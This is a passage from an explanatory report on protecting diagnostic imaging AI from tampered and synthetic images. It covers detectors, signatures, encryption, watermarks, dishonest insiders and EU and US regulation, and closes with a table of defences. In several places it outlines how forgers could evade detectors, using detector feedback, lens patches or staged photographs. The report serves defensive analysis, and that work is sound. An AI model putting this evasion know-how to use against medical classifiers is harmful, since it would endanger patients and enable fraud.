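More training images alone don't solve this. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Detectors Fail*, a study of general images, that even large collections cover too little of what generators can produce. They use the detector's mistakes to steer a generator toward realistic images that are hard to classify, then train the detector on those images. This improved detection of images from unfamiliar generators. But a forger with access to a detector could also use its output to improve forgeries, much as a GAN's generator improves using feedback from its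 discriminator. Unlimited public access to a detector may therefore help forgers evade it.

### Proving that a file has not changed

Detectors estimate from an image's pixels whether somebody has tampered with it. *Provenance*, verifiable evidence of where an image came from and whether it has changed, avoids this guesswork. It relies on a hash and a digital signature.

A *hash* is a short number computed from a file. A toy hash function might multiply each pixel's value by its position, add the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by 30. For an image with four pixels of values 52, 61, 70 and 58, the sum is 52 + 122 + 210 + 232 = 616, and the hash is 16. Brightening the third pixel by one grey level raises the sum to 619 and changes the hash to 19. Many other sets of four pixels also give 16, so someone could easily alter the image without changing its hash. A real hash function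 such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash.

A hash stored beside the image isn't enough, because a forger could alter the image and replace the hash as well. A *digital signature* prevents this with a pair of keys, one secret and one public. In a toy example, the scanner's secret key is 7, and the public key is the numbers 3 and 33. To sign the hash 16, the scanner computes 16⁷, divides by 33 and stores the remainder, 25. A recipient uses the public key to compute 25³, which is 15,625, and divides by 33. The remainder is 16, which matches the hash the recipient calculates from the image. If the pixels had changed, the recipient would calculate a different hash, such as 19, which wouldn't match. The forger would need the secret key to make a valid signature for 19. Anyone could work out the secret key from numbers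 this small, so real keys have hundreds of digits.

The signature check detects any later change to the image equally well, whether it is a shift of one grey level or a painted tumour, however realistic the tumour looks. A synthetic image also fails the check because it has no valid scanner signature. Software can check every image automatically before the diagnostic AI or the radiologist opens it. If an attacker alters only the copy being sent to the AI server, the server can reject that copy.

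The recipient must also refuse unsigned images, because otherwise a forger can just delete the signature. That is difficult for a hospital with years of unsigned scans in its archive and patients who bring discs from elsewhere. Legitimate changes, such as compressing an image to save space, can also alter its pixels and invalidate the signature, so each program that makes such a change has to check the old signature and add its own.

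The DICOM standard has allowed signatures inside image files since the early 2000s. The device that creates an image can sign it, and so can a person who approves it. *Encrypted transfer* also protects images by scrambling the file while it travels between machines. With proper identity checks at both ends, it stops somebody who has connected a device to the cable, as was done in the 2019 hospital test, from altering images in transit. It doesn't protect an image altered before it is sent or later in the archive.

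A *watermark* is a pattern hidden in an image's pixels. A fragile watermark breaks wherever somebody edits the image, so it can show which part has changed, and it stays with the image even if the accompanying data are lost. However, adding a watermark slightly changes the medical image. Some companies also put watermarks into the output of their image generators to identify it as synthetic. That helps against a careless forger, but someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

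There seems to be no reliable count of how many hospitals sign or encrypt their images in 2026, but the available evidence is discouraging. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues wrote that some PACS products offered signatures but that they had not seen a hospital use them, and they found no medical product that used watermarks. None of the open imaging servers that Yaben and colleagues found in January 2026 used encryption, though such servers are probably worse protected than most. A hospital can't sign images at capture if its scanner doesn't support it, and scanners often stay in use for ten years or more.

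### When the person with the camera is the attacker

A signature proves that a file hasn't changed since the device signed it, but not that the image accurately showed the patient in the first place. If an ophthalmologist sticks an adversarial patch on the camera lens, the camera will sign a photograph that contains the patch. A dermatologist can turn the camera to an angle that fools the classifier, or photograph a picture of somebody else's melanoma on a screen, and the camera will sign those images too. The X-rays of the Wisconsin dentist who drilled into teeth before X-raying them would also have had valid signatures.

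An administrator who controls the device may also load a false image before the device signs it, or copy the secret key. Manufacturers can make copying harder by keeping the key in a chip that doesn't release it. But the device's owner has plenty of time alone with it, which an outside hacker usually lacks.

Signatures would still limit what a dishonest provider can do. In the New Mexico case, the dental board had to compare photocopies because the dentist held the originals. If the insurer had accepted only signed X-rays, the dentist could not have used editing software to add decay to an old one.

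A payer could go further and require the device to send a hash of every image to an independent register when the image is taken. The register would show how many images were taken without revealing their contents. A dermatologist who photographed a mole from five angles and submitted one picture would then have to account for the other four. Each may have been left out for an innocent reason, such as poor focus, but the same pattern across hundreds of patients would be hard to explain.

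For the remaining cases, protection has to come from outside the image. Pathology results after surgery, a second examination by an independent doctor, and billing statistics can all contradict a photograph with a valid signature.

### What regulators require

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets cybersecurity rules for medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. It has covered new marketing applications since March 29, 2023. The manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure, plan how to find and fix weaknesses after sale, supply updates, and list the software components. The law does not mention adversarial examples or false images.

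The FDA's guidance is more specific, though not binding. It recommends that devices check whether incoming data have changed, but warns that this proves only that the data are intact, not that they are valid. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices also lists "model evasion", which means designing an input to make a model err, as a threat for manufacturers to consider.

These rules apply to manufacturers and don't require hospitals to turn on the signatures or encryption that their equipment offers. An insurer's claims software may not count as a medical device, although it is the most likely target of the hypothetical billing fraud.

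Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Most diagnostic AI will count as high-risk, because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale.

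The wording leaves two gaps. "Where appropriate" sets no minimum level of robustness, so a developer might comply by using a detector that an informed attacker can evade. The general duty concerns unauthorised third parties, but a doctor who submits a perturbed photograph is an authorised user. The clause on inputs probably covers the doctor, since it does not say who designed them. It less clearly covers a painted tumour, because a model that reports a tumour in such an image has arguably made no mistake.

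Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. The law firm CMS lists medical devices among these products. The rules apply earlier, from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems that affect access to essential services, which could include software that a public authority uses to decide who is eligible for health care.

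Article 15 may not fully apply to these products even after the 2028 date. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes a European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the EU's medical device rules the main framework for them. Those rules already require manufacturers to specify IT security measures, including protection against unauthorised access, but they do not mention adversarial examples. If the proposal passes, Article 15's effect in medicine may depend on how much of it the Commission writes into the device rules.

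### Which defence stops which attack

The table summarises the defences. In it, an "outside attacker" is someone who has to break into the hospital's systems, and an "inside attacker" is someone entitled to make or submit the image, such as a dishonest provider.

| Defence | Adversarial perturbation | Content manipulation | Synthetic image | Outside attacker | Inside attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
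| Adversarial training | Partial, for changes of the kind used in training | None | None | Works equally well whoever sends the image | Same, but weaker if the insider has a copy of the model |
| Perturbation detector | Strong against ordinary attacks, much weaker against informed ones | None | None | Useful | Useful until the insider learns what passes |
| Detector of edited or synthetic images | Not designed for it | Good for familiar editors, near chance for CT-GAN removals | Good for familiar generators, weaker for new ones | Useful | Useful until the insider learns what passes |
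| Signature at capture | Catches any later change | Catches any later change | Exposes it, if the recipient rejects unsigned images | Strong unless the attacker steals the key | Stops later editing, but not a patch on the lens, a staged picture or misuse of the device |
| Encrypted transfer | Only while the file travels | Only while the file travels | Only while the file travels | Strong on the network, none in the archive | None |
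| Fragile watermark | Can reveal later changes | Can reveal and locate later changes | Exposes it, if the recipient expects a watermark | Useful, but apparently not in use | Weak if the insider can add the watermark |
| Independent reading by a clinician | Strong when the image has one clear reading | Weak | Moderate, better with earlier scans | Useful | None if the clinician is the fraudster |
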